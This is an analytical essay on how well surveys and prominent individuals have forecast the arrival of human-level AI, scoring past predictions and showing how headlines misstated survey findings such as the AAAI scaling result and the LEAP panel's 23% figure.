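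The council should be judged by its own definition, but that definition is open to interpretation. No person can do the full range of cognitive tasks, so "as advanced as a person" could mean as good as an average adult at everything or as good as a competent professional at each job. AI might meet the first standard years before the second, say in 2030 and 2038, and people would then disagree about whose forecast was right.

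Holdren and Smith's "very unlikely" is harder to score, because even an event with a 10% chance sometimes happens. If the phrase is read as 10%, the forecast's Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.01 if 2036 ends without general AI and 0.81 if general AI arrives before then. Compared with a 50% forecast, the evidence would count against theirs by five to one if general AI arrived, and in its favour by only 1.8 to one if it did not.

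The case that both statements already look too confident starts with the council's list of signs that general AI was approaching, which its officials had gathered from researchers. One sign was a single method that could handle work which had previously needed several. Another was transfer learning, in which a program uses what it learned on one task to pick up others. The council's example was a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Large language models clearly show both signs. A third sign was success at broader and less structured tasks, and the council's example was a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Nobody has built one, although software can do a far wider range of tasks than it could in 2016.

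Someone who put the chance at 10% over 20 years, spread evenly, and learned nothing new in the first ten should now put it at about 5%. Hardly any informed forecast is that low. Even the spring panel's median answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039 (an 80% chance that AGI comes this century, times a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 if it does). The panel also used a stricter standard than the council, requiring the system to outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation.

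There are also serious reasons to think the statements may yet hold. The same panel's answers imply that general AI probably won't arrive by October 2036. The strongest results so far come from mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, but much of what people do can't be checked this way. Past enthusiasm is another reason for caution. The National Science and Technology Council cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI within the next 20 years, and Müller and Bostrom remarked that forecasts tend to cluster at "in 25 years or so" no matter when one asks. Forecasters who gave that answer in the 1970s had also seen real progress.

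Past failures aren't sufficient evidence on their own, because no system of the 1970s could write a good school essay or help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Under the council's definition, "very unlikely" is no longer accurate, and "not for at least decades" could now turn out right or wrong. The claim is much more likely to hold for full automation, since even Erdil's median forecast of 2040 falls after the deadline.

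## How deep was the disagreement, and did the dissenters forecast better?

Most of the forecasts discussed so far are medians or averages, but many researchers gave forecasts far from these. Some expected human-level AI within a few years, some in the twenty-second century and some never. If one of these groups understood AI better than the rest, its forecasts would be more useful than any median.

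### How far apart the answers were

For the year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), Müller and Bostrom reported a median of 2040, a mean of 2081 and a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean) of 153 years. The answers can't have been spread symmetrically around the mean, because one standard deviation below it is 1928 and the form accepted no year before 2012.

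A few very late answers must therefore account for much of the 153-year standard deviation. The form allowed any year up to 5000, and among the 163 people who named a year, a single answer of 4000 would have produced a standard deviation of about 150. The figure therefore doesn't mean that two typical respondents were 150 years apart.

The spread of answers shows that every group had at least one member who expected a very long wait. Among the most-cited authors, the mean was 2072 and the standard deviation 110 years. Nobody could answer more than 60 years below that mean without naming a year already past, so somebody must have answered at least 110 years above it, in 2182 or later. By the same reasoning, at least one attendee of the AGI conferences answered 2217 or later, even though the attendees as a group gave the earliest dates.

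For the 2016 researcher survey, Grace and colleagues reported "large inter-subject variation" but showed individual forecasts of HLMI only as curves on a graph. Scott Alexander described the range best, as running from near-certainty of HLMI by 2035 to a chance of 20% or less by 2100. The paper does give figures for two questions about the two years after HLMI. The median chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all tasks in that time was 10%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. The median chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology was 20%, and the middle half ran from 5% to 50%.

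Respondents were even more divided about whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The shares choosing each of five probability ranges, from "quite likely" down to "quite unlikely", were 12%, 17%, 21%, 24% and 26%. An even split would have put 20% in each range.

### What researchers thought their colleagues thought

AI Impacts found in 2016 that more than half of those asked thought their own views on the timing of HLMI were close to the typical researcher's. They could all have been right only if the answers near the middle were close together.

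The same team asked what people who worried about AI misunderstood, and 74 respondents wrote an answer. Thirteen said people underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate of progress, and two said people overestimated it. These respondents mostly saw themselves as correcting an over-excited public, which may have made disagreement among researchers harder to notice.

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) measured such errors directly in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. In May and June 2022, they asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements. Respondents also guessed what share of the field would agree, in bands of 20 percentage points. The results come from 327 people who had each written at least two recent papers for the field's main conferences, about 5% of all such researchers.

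Respondents most misjudged their field's views on scale. One survey statement was that existing techniques, with all the computing power and data that could become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of the field would agree, but only 17% of respondents did.

Respondents made the opposite mistake about methods that build in expert knowledge and underestimated how many people supported them. Half thought that explicit linguistic structures would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of strong assumptions designed by experts. Respondents' estimates of support for these two views and a similar one were 12 to 19 points too low.

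They guessed their colleagues' views on AGI much more accurately. 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards it, and the typical guess was also that the field was split about evenly. So researchers can know that their field is divided. They seem to do worse when one side is much more visible than the other, and in 2022 the most visible work was on ever-larger models.

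More confident people did not make more accurate guesses. The few who were "completely confident" were off by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were "slightly confident".

The sample may explain some of why respondents overestimated support for scaling. They were asked to guess the opinion of the whole field, but the 17% describes only those who answered. Of these, 58% were in the United States, and many had heard of the survey on Twitter. Still, the guesses would be right only if support for scaling were nearly three times as common in the field as among the respondents, which is hard to believe.

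A reporter who asked one of these experts in 2022 how many colleagues believed in scaling would probably have heard "about half". No survey in the 2010s tested experts' guesses about when their colleagues expected AGI in this way, but officials and journalists who relied on conversations with experts in 2016 were asking for the same kind of guess.

### Whether it was possible, and by what method

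Researchers also disagreed about whether human-level AI was possible, although the share who said "never" depended on the question. At the 2006 anniversary conference, two-fifths of voters said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The organisers also asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, and only 14% said never, according to Müller and Bostrom. Some of the doubters apparently thought that a machine could simulate human thought but not every aspect of human intelligence.

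The Oxford poll's question about research approaches gives the best picture of the dispute over methods. Respondents could give several answers, and the table compares some of these with what has driven progress since then, mainly large language models.

| Approach | Chosen by | Part in progress up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Small |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that join separate parts for memory, planning and so on) | 42.0% | Small |
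| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Small, apart from the original idea of a neural network |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | Central |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | Central |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | Central |
| Embodied systems (learning through a body) | 34.9% | Small so far |
| Methods completely unknown at the time | 32.5% | Debatable: the transformer, the network design behind language models, dates from 2017 |
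| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | None |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | Useful for checking proofs and programs |

The three central ingredients came fourth, fifth and sixth. At most 35.5% of respondents chose all three, and the true share may be far lower, since the published figures don't show which choices went together. The top three approaches all involved learning from how people think or how brains work. These approaches did not produce the systems that write essays and prove theorems, though they may still be needed to reach HLMI, which hasn't arrived.

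Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. For example, those who favoured neural networks did not expect HLMI noticeably sooner. Two people could therefore agree on 2040 while one expected HLMI to come from neural networks and the other from brain emulation, and a median date would not show their disagreement.

By 2016 machine-learning researchers thought that cheaper computing had mattered as much to AI progress as better algorithms. Grace's team asked groups of about 60 to 70 respondents how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if one of its inputs had grown more slowly. The median answer was 30% less with half as much researcher effort, and 40% less with half as much funding or half as much effort on training data. It was 50% less if algorithms had improved half as much, or if the cost of computing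 had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20. Giving hardware this much credit for past progress is still very different from believing that computing and data would be enough in future, which only 17% of respondents believed in the later NLP survey.

### The wall and the bitter lesson

The best-known argument that deep learning would stall came from Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, wrote that the technique "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. He set out ten problems, most of which *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) lists. He argued that networks did badly in situations only slightly different from their training, had no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as clauses inside sentences, and struggled with open-ended inference. They also could not distinguish causes from correlations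 by themselves, and were hard to understand or to combine with existing knowledge, even well-established physics.

The 2018 review likened this list to Hubert Dreyfus's critique of an earlier generation of AI, though Dreyfus attacked the whole enterprise. Marcus wrote that deep learning was unlikely to disappear, "nor should it", but he thought it would have to be combined with other techniques to reach AGI.

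Richard Sutton, one of the researchers on Alexander's 2015 list, argued the opposite in his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", a line that Michael and colleagues quote. His evidence was the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, he wrote, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but simpler programs that relied on search or learning overtook theirs as computers became faster.

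Neither man gave a date or a measure of success, so their arguments can't be scored like forecasts. If Marcus meant by a "wall" that deep learning would soon stop producing large advances, he was wrong. The language models that followed transfer what they have learned across thousands of tasks and handle nested clauses easily, although their inner workings are still hard to understand. If he meant only that deep learning alone would not reach AGI, the question is open. The recent proofs in mathematics don't settle it, because neural networks found them but in several cases a logic-based program, Lean, checked every step. Both sides can cite that combination as support.

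Sutton's general expectation has fared better. The most successful systems since 2019 have relied on general learning methods and huge amounts of computing, with very little built-in linguistics. Michael and colleagues were surprised that 61% of their respondents expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to draw clearly on recent linguistics or cognitive science, because the leading systems of 2022 did not. But besides enlarging old designs, companies changed how they trained models, for example by rewarding them for correct answers to problems that a computer could check. The believers in scale were right about the general direction, but they may have underestimated how much else would be needed.

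### Rodney Brooks's list

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of forecasts with dates, which few people on either side had done. The forecasts covered self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and he promised to review them every January until 2050. He wrote that human-level intelligence was "really, really hard" and that the field was "less than 1% of the way there", a percentage he admitted he had made up. He expected only "point solutions for a long, long time to come", not a general intelligence that could suddenly do all sorts of things.

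The table lists some of Brooks's forecasts about AI, robots and driverless taxis. "Not before" stands for his phrase "no earlier than", so such a forecast is right even if the event never happens. The verdicts are based partly on his own reports of what robots can do.

| Forecast of January 2018 | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Disputed |
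| A conversational system that keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | In the lab not before 2023, in use in 2025 | Disputed |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with any pick-up and drop-off point | Not before 2032 | Wrong on the ordinary meaning; Brooks disagrees |
| More limited driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Almost certainly right |
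| A lab robot that carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Not before 2025 | Right |
| A lab robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | Right |
| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Very probably right |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| An AI system with a continuous existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |
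| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his forecasts had "held up pretty well", though they were slightly too optimistic overall. He was right about robots. He reported that no lab had shown a home robot that could handle clutter and even a single step, and that learning methods had not sped up the slow progress on robotic hands. This fits the 2016 survey's list of tasks, where folding laundry and assembling LEGO are among the clearest failures.

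His forecast about the "next big thing" is harder to judge. Brooks counts it as correct because large language models became famous in 2023 and the paper behind them had appeared in 2017, before he wrote. But he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models are deep learning. He clarified what he meant within days of the original post. When a commenter he addressed as Yann objected that the general idea of deep learning was "simply not going away", just as heat engines had not disappeared with steam engines, Brooks replied that he agreed and expected only the hype to move to something new. On that reading he was right, although he says he had no idea the new thing would be language models.

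He says his forecast about the conversational system was too optimistic, because current models have no proper long-term memory. A more generous judge might count the notes that some chatbots keep about their users between conversations as long-term memory.

The most serious dispute is over driverless taxis. In 2025 Waymo ran them in five major US cities, and passengers could choose pick-up points within its service areas. Brooks (2026), *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, argues that this is not what companies had promised, because people still help the cars. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for human confirmation that they blocked junctions.

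These are good reasons to doubt that the cars are fully independent, but the entry in the 2018 list does not require full independence. Brooks also does not apply that requirement consistently. He agreed to count services with remote helpers when judging his forecast about 50 cities, since Waymo would fall short of 50 anyway. If he also counted them for the 2032 forecast, that forecast would already have failed.

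The list is also a weaker test than its length suggests. Eight of the 14 entries on AI and robotics give only an earliest date, so they can be wrong only if the event happens sooner. A person who thought none of these things would ever happen would get all eight right. Many of the forecasts also follow from a single belief, that new technology takes longer to reach everyday use than people expect. Several of them coming true is good evidence for that belief, but not as good as the same number of unrelated successes.

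### Dates for human-level AI

Two well-known optimists named dates long before most researchers took the question seriously. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that computers would match human intelligence by 2029, and later made a public bet that one would pass a demanding Turing test by then. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that his forecast for human-level AI had a most likely year of 2025 and a mean of 2028. His forecast hardly changed after that. In 2025, according to a collection of forecasts compiled by jessicata, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, Legg said that his forecast now meant "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years!"

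For his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, the futurist Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI and asked each for a year by which AGI would be at least 50% likely. Eighteen answered, and their average was 2099. Only two let him print their names beside their dates. Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and Brooks gave the latest, 2200. The other 16 answers ranged from 2036 to 2188.

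None of these forecasts has failed. Legg's most likely year has passed, but even the most likely single year can have a low probability, and his even-odds date has not yet come. Kurzweil's date is three years away. Brooks's date is beyond the lifetime of anyone who heard it in 2018, but AGI in the next decade would make his forecast look very poor.

Opinion has clearly moved toward the optimists. The 2023 survey's date for HLMI was 14 years earlier than the 2016 survey's, and Legg now thinks a less demanding version of AGI is more likely than not by 2028. But Kurzweil will have been wrong if 2029 ends without anything close to human-level AI, no matter how many people came to agree with him in 2026.

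### Picking winners afterwards

People who were right about AI in the past may not be right about what comes next, because with enough forecasters, some will be right by luck. If 200 commentators each made five yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin, on average about six of them ($200/2^5 = 6.25$) would get all five right. Those six would seem to have unusual foresight, and the other 194 would be ignored. Luck can also explain accurate dates. The 163 people who named a year in the Oxford poll gave such a wide range of answers that, if HLMI arrives in the next few decades, somebody will probably have been close.

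Repeating a forecast also makes a forecaster more likely to seem right. According to Jessicata's collection, Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person the next year. In 2025 he said that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, would come the next year "for sure". Someone who says this every year will be right at most once, and people will probably remember that time. Warnings that progress will hit a wall, such as Marcus's in 2012 and 2018, have the same advantage, since progress in any technique slows eventually.

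A fair test needs forecasts that people wrote down in advance, with clear terms, and somebody has to count all of them. Brooks comes closer to this than almost anyone, but even his record is selective and has changed over time. He says he nearly predicted in 2018 when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew too little about the subject. That was sensible, but it means the list contains only the forecasts he was comfortable publishing. He later added a category of "hemming and hawing" for events that seem to have happened but, in his view, have not really happened. His 2026 list also gives 2021 as the earliest date for a first, limited taxi service, where the original post gives 2022. Readers can catch this small error only because the original post is still online.

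How accurate a forecaster appears also depends on who does the scoring. Kurzweil judged that 86% of his 1999 predictions about 2009 were correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong checked a sample and rated fewer than half as true or mostly true.

Jessicata scored 11 forecasts about 2025, ten by other people and one of jessicata's own. One was correct, one was partly correct and nine were wrong or probably wrong. Eight of those nine overestimated AI, and the other, which jessicata made in 2023, underestimated it. Marcus made the correct forecast, that no single system would manage more than four of a set list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

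The sceptics' apparently clear win may partly reflect a selection effect. As jessicata warned, people who expect AI to be impressive soon are more likely to make striking forecasts about the near future. Several of the misses were also close. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, less than 11 months after the deadline. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, by the end of 2025. The best model then had 37.2%, but in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools. Both forecasts were wrong about 2025, but concluding from them that such results were decades away would have been a much larger mistake.

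The best available comparison for the 2010s is between Brooks's list and the 2016 researcher survey, because both put dates on specific abilities. Brooks did better on robots. Survey respondents who named years gave an even chance that robots could fold laundry as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, while Brooks did not expect dexterous hands to be generally available before 2030. On driving, respondents gave even odds that machines could do a truck driver's whole job by about 2027, which now looks too early, while Brooks put flexible driverless taxis at least five years later than that, which was too late. Both expected substantial progress on language by the mid-2020s and were roughly right.

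Brooks's list, the one detailed record that a prominent sceptic left from those years, has no entry for mathematics or programming. The survey covered both, and its respondents' forecasts for the hardest mathematics were decades too late. The list therefore can't show whether Brooks would have forecast the fastest-improving abilities any better.

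## How should a claim about what AI experts think be read today?

No individual forecaster of the 2010s left a record good enough to replace the surveys, so anyone who wants to know what AI experts think still has to rely on reports of group opinion. The mistakes in the older reports suggest six questions to ask about a new one. Their order matters because a good answer to a later question usually can't make up for a bad answer to an earlier one.

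1. Whom did the surveyors ask? In the Oxford poll, people from the AGI conferences expected human-level machines eight to ten years sooner than the other groups did.
2. Who answered? People who refuse on principle may think differently from those who reply, even if the two groups match in age, country and citations.
3. What exact question did they get? In 2016, replacing "every task" with "every occupation" moved the forecast date by 77 years.
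4. How far apart were the answers? A median of 2050 can come from people who all chose 2050, or from people whose answers ran from next year to never.
5. Does the summary match the question? Etzioni asked AAAI fellows when superintelligence would arrive, and the headline on his article was about whether it was a threat.
6. How did the same group's earlier forecasts turn out? An accurate report of what people expect is a poor guide to the future if they have usually been wrong about the subject.

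### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, to avoid many of the older surveys' faults. Most earlier surveyors had questioned researchers who had published conference papers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, instead sought the people officials would be most likely to consult. They drew up lists of prominent computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, and their first report gives the forecasts of 339 experts. They put the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", most of whom earned that name by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament.

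Panellists answer a new set of questions every month. Each question comes with background figures and a rule for deciding the outcome, and panellists earn more if their forecasts are accurate. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 12 minutes for the 2016 researcher survey.

"Expert" has a broad meaning here. A breakdown of 280 participants includes 96 from the policy lists, 66 from economics, 61 from computer science and 57 from industry, so more than half came from outside technical AI work. This mix probably affected the results less than the AGI attendees affected those of the Oxford poll, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups' forecasts.

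The 280 participants are about 7% of the 4,013 names on the lists, and for industry the figure is only 3.5%. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups, which left their main conclusions unchanged. As with the 2016 and 2023 surveys, such weighting can't account for opinions that public records don't show.

The panel's public sample expects slower progress than its experts do on most questions. For example, the median expert thought AI would score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the median member of the public thought 50%. In Walsh's 2017 survey, by contrast, non-experts expected human-level machines decades sooner than experts did, but those non-experts had just read an article about AI. The panel's result supports the suspicion that they were enthusiasts, though opinion may also have changed in the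 eight years between the surveys.

### A median of 2050, with a condition

The panel's best-known date comes from its survey of April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and in which year this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, be on sale, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

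The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would reach such agreement before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for this result gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI and leaves out the "if". After accounting for the chance that the condition isn't met, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens in about 2057 on a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures. Multiplying medians is only approximate, but it puts the median forecast roughly seven years later than the heading does.

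A footnote in the same article gives another version of the question: in what year will a commercial system first beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks? This version has no vote and no cost limit, and it compares AI with the best person instead of the top tenth of professionals. The vote matters because a panel could take years to agree that AGI had arrived, or could agree too early. A vote in 2050 would also need a panel, but Murphy and colleagues have committed to monthly surveys for at least three years.

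The dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 describe the typical expert's own uncertainty, so they don't show how much the experts disagreed with each other. In the panel's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that such disagreement accounted for about half of all the variation in the forecasts. A fair summary of the spring result is that the typical expert on the panel saw roughly a 40% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2050 that AGI existed.

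### Twenty-three per cent of what?

The panel's first report, published on 10 November 2025, contained a more serious mismatch. Murphy and colleagues wrote three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. They reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario, and contrasted that figure with company leaders' much bolder claims.

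The experts had answered a different question, about what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The 23% was therefore a forecast share of votes, and people with very different beliefs could give the same answer. Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress is 10% likely, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 17% to choose it even if it doesn't. Another thinks rapid progress is 30% likely, and expects those shares to be 70% and 3%. Their forecasts of the vote are

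$$0.1(80\%) + 0.9(17\%) \approx 23\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3(70\%) + 0.7(3\%) \approx 23\%.$$

Critics on an online forum pointed out the problem within days. Within about three weeks of publication, the researchers had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". They defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, so nobody could score a direct forecast or pay for its accuracy, whereas anyone can count a vote. This is a good reason to ask about the vote, but not to report the answer as the chance of rapid progress. One critic suggested asking for both a direct forecast and a prediction of the vote, which would have solved the problem.

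Even the corrected sentence may not be quite right, because at least one participant later admitted misreading the question as asking for a probability. Respondents also had no way to say that none of the three scenarios fitted, so someone who expected much less progress than the slow scenario described still had to forecast votes for the same three. The slow scenario was fairly ambitious, with AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes.

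Gizmodo reported that the experts gave the technology leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening". The journalist repeated the original report faithfully, so a reader could have found the mistake only by checking the questionnaire.

### Will scaling lead to AGI?

The same checking is useful for a result that critics of the AI industry often quote. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. The panel's 24 researchers included Rodney Brooks, Oren Etzioni and Stuart Russell. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% of those who answered thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

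Of the survey's 475 respondents, just over half were in North America and about a fifth were students. Most (67%) worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, so the people who build the largest models were a small part of the sample, although they know the most about scaling and have the most to gain from believing in it.

Many reports gave the result as 76% of 475 people. But AAAI let respondents choose which of its report's 17 topics to answer questions about, so 475 is the right base only if everyone chose AGI. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other "embodied" AI. If AGI was as popular as reasoning, about 200 of 260 people gave the sceptical answer. That would still be a large majority, but only of the people who chose to answer questions about AGI.

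The question also set no date, so a respondent who expected some new idea to produce AGI by 2030 could give the same answer as one who expected AGI never to arrive. It did not define scaling either. Since 2024, companies have made models larger but have also trained them to work through problems step by step, and researchers could reasonably disagree about whether that training is a new approach.

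Several headlines went further than the survey answers. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models. This matters little, because anyone who doubts that all current approaches would be enough should also doubt that one of them would be. "Dead end" is a bigger change, because a technique can be insufficient by itself and still be a large part of the solution. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, far more respondents saw large models as a significant step towards AGI than thought scaling would be enough even for their own field.

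Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End* used the same phrase and added a judgement about investment, which the question did not cover. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* changed "unlikely" to a flat statement that scaling "will not be sufficient". On TechSpot, zohaibahd's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* gave the numbers correctly, but its headline was about strategy. A company might sensibly spend money on a method with a 25% chance of producing AGI, or on one that would produce something profitable along the way.

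Two other outlets described a majority as a consensus. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) called the 76% an "overwhelming consensus", although nearly a quarter of those who answered had not chosen either sceptical option. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported the main result more carefully and described the sample. But it also reported a "strong consensus" that human-like reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. AAAI's figure was 61.8% of the people who had chosen the reasoning questions. That is about 160 people, or a third of everyone who took the survey.

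### "Obvious to everyone"

Some claims about expert opinion are not based on any survey. In 2025, Russell told New Scientist that about a year earlier it had started to become "obvious to everyone" that the benefits of conventional scaling had plateaued. Landymore quoted the remark just after giving the AAAI result, so a reader could easily assume the claim came from the survey.

The survey can't support Russell's claim. Respondents were asked whether scaling would lead to AGI, and someone can doubt that while believing that larger models are still improving. Their answers also reflect what they thought at the time, not a year earlier. Landymore's own article includes a counterexample to "everyone". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in December that the easy gains were over but that the industry could "just keep scaling up", though he had a commercial reason to say so.

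Russell has worked in the field for decades and may have accurately described the views of the people he talks to. But the 2022 survey of language researchers found that experts were especially poor at guessing their colleagues' views on scale. Russell was more careful when he told Live Science that "many experts" thought the AI boom was a bubble. "Many" could mean fifty people, so the statement is almost certainly true but gives little information about the field.

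Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia and another member of the same presidential panel, made nearly the opposite claim. He told Gizmodo that most of the public and the scientific community, including AI researchers, underestimated the best AI systems. He thought perceptions lagged a year or two behind the technology. The article cites no survey to support this either.

The closest thing to a test of the two views is a question in AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter that Brooks chaired. 79% of respondents disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality, a figure Live Science repeated as evidence of the industry's problems. But the wording did not distinguish between overrating AI and underrating it, so Kautz could also have disagreed. Another answer suggests that most respondents did mean AI was overrated, since 74% said that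 hype was driving the direction of research. However, only 36% of the survey's participants chose this topic, and people annoyed by hype had an obvious reason to choose it. AAAI warned readers to keep the respondents' self-selection in mind.

### How forecasts made since 2022 have turned out

Recent forecasts give some support to Kautz's claim. In 2022, experts expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035, according to Gizmodo. AI reached it in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY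 of questions about long passages of text.

The panel soon made the same mistake. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader commented below the Forecasting Research Institute's article that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The experts' forecast for 2026 was equivalent to solving about two, so GPT-5.2 reached the score they expected for 2030 nearly five years early by solving about three more problems.

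In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI models would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR in hours of skilled human work. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed and more than seven months before the end of the year, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was slightly below the experts' median but within the range of the panel's forecasts.

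One of the events in the panel's longer-range forecasts has already happened. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%, according to Murphy and colleagues. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 fits that description and came about 14 years before the deadline. If the institute scores the question as a "yes", the median forecast will get a Brier score of 0.16, the most confident quarter will score better than 0.04, and the most doubtful quarter worse than 0.49.

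Scoring the panel's forecasts for 2040 today will always favour the people who expected the most progress, because we can already count the events that have happened but can't rule out the others until 2040. The forecasts of olympiad medals and of scores for a particular year are fairer evidence, since they could have been wrong in either direction.

Some forecasters did better. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025, and they were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. The table gives their median forecasts for three other benchmarks.

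| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

Just before or while respondents answered, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that raised the record on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Those who had seen the results had less of the rise left to predict.

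These forecasters would do badly on the first two of the six questions. They came mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome. But a group can be unrepresentative of AI researchers and still forecast well. These forecasters did not do well on everything, though. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

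### Experts, trends and practised forecasters

Instead of asking people for forecasts, one can extend the trend in past results. This takes little effort, anyone can check it, and it doesn't depend on intuition about what machines can do. It would have helped with Cybench, a test of hacking skill on which the 421 forecasters were 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the explanations that some of them had written, and one reason for the error was apparently that people had argued from how hard the test seemed instead of extending its past scores.

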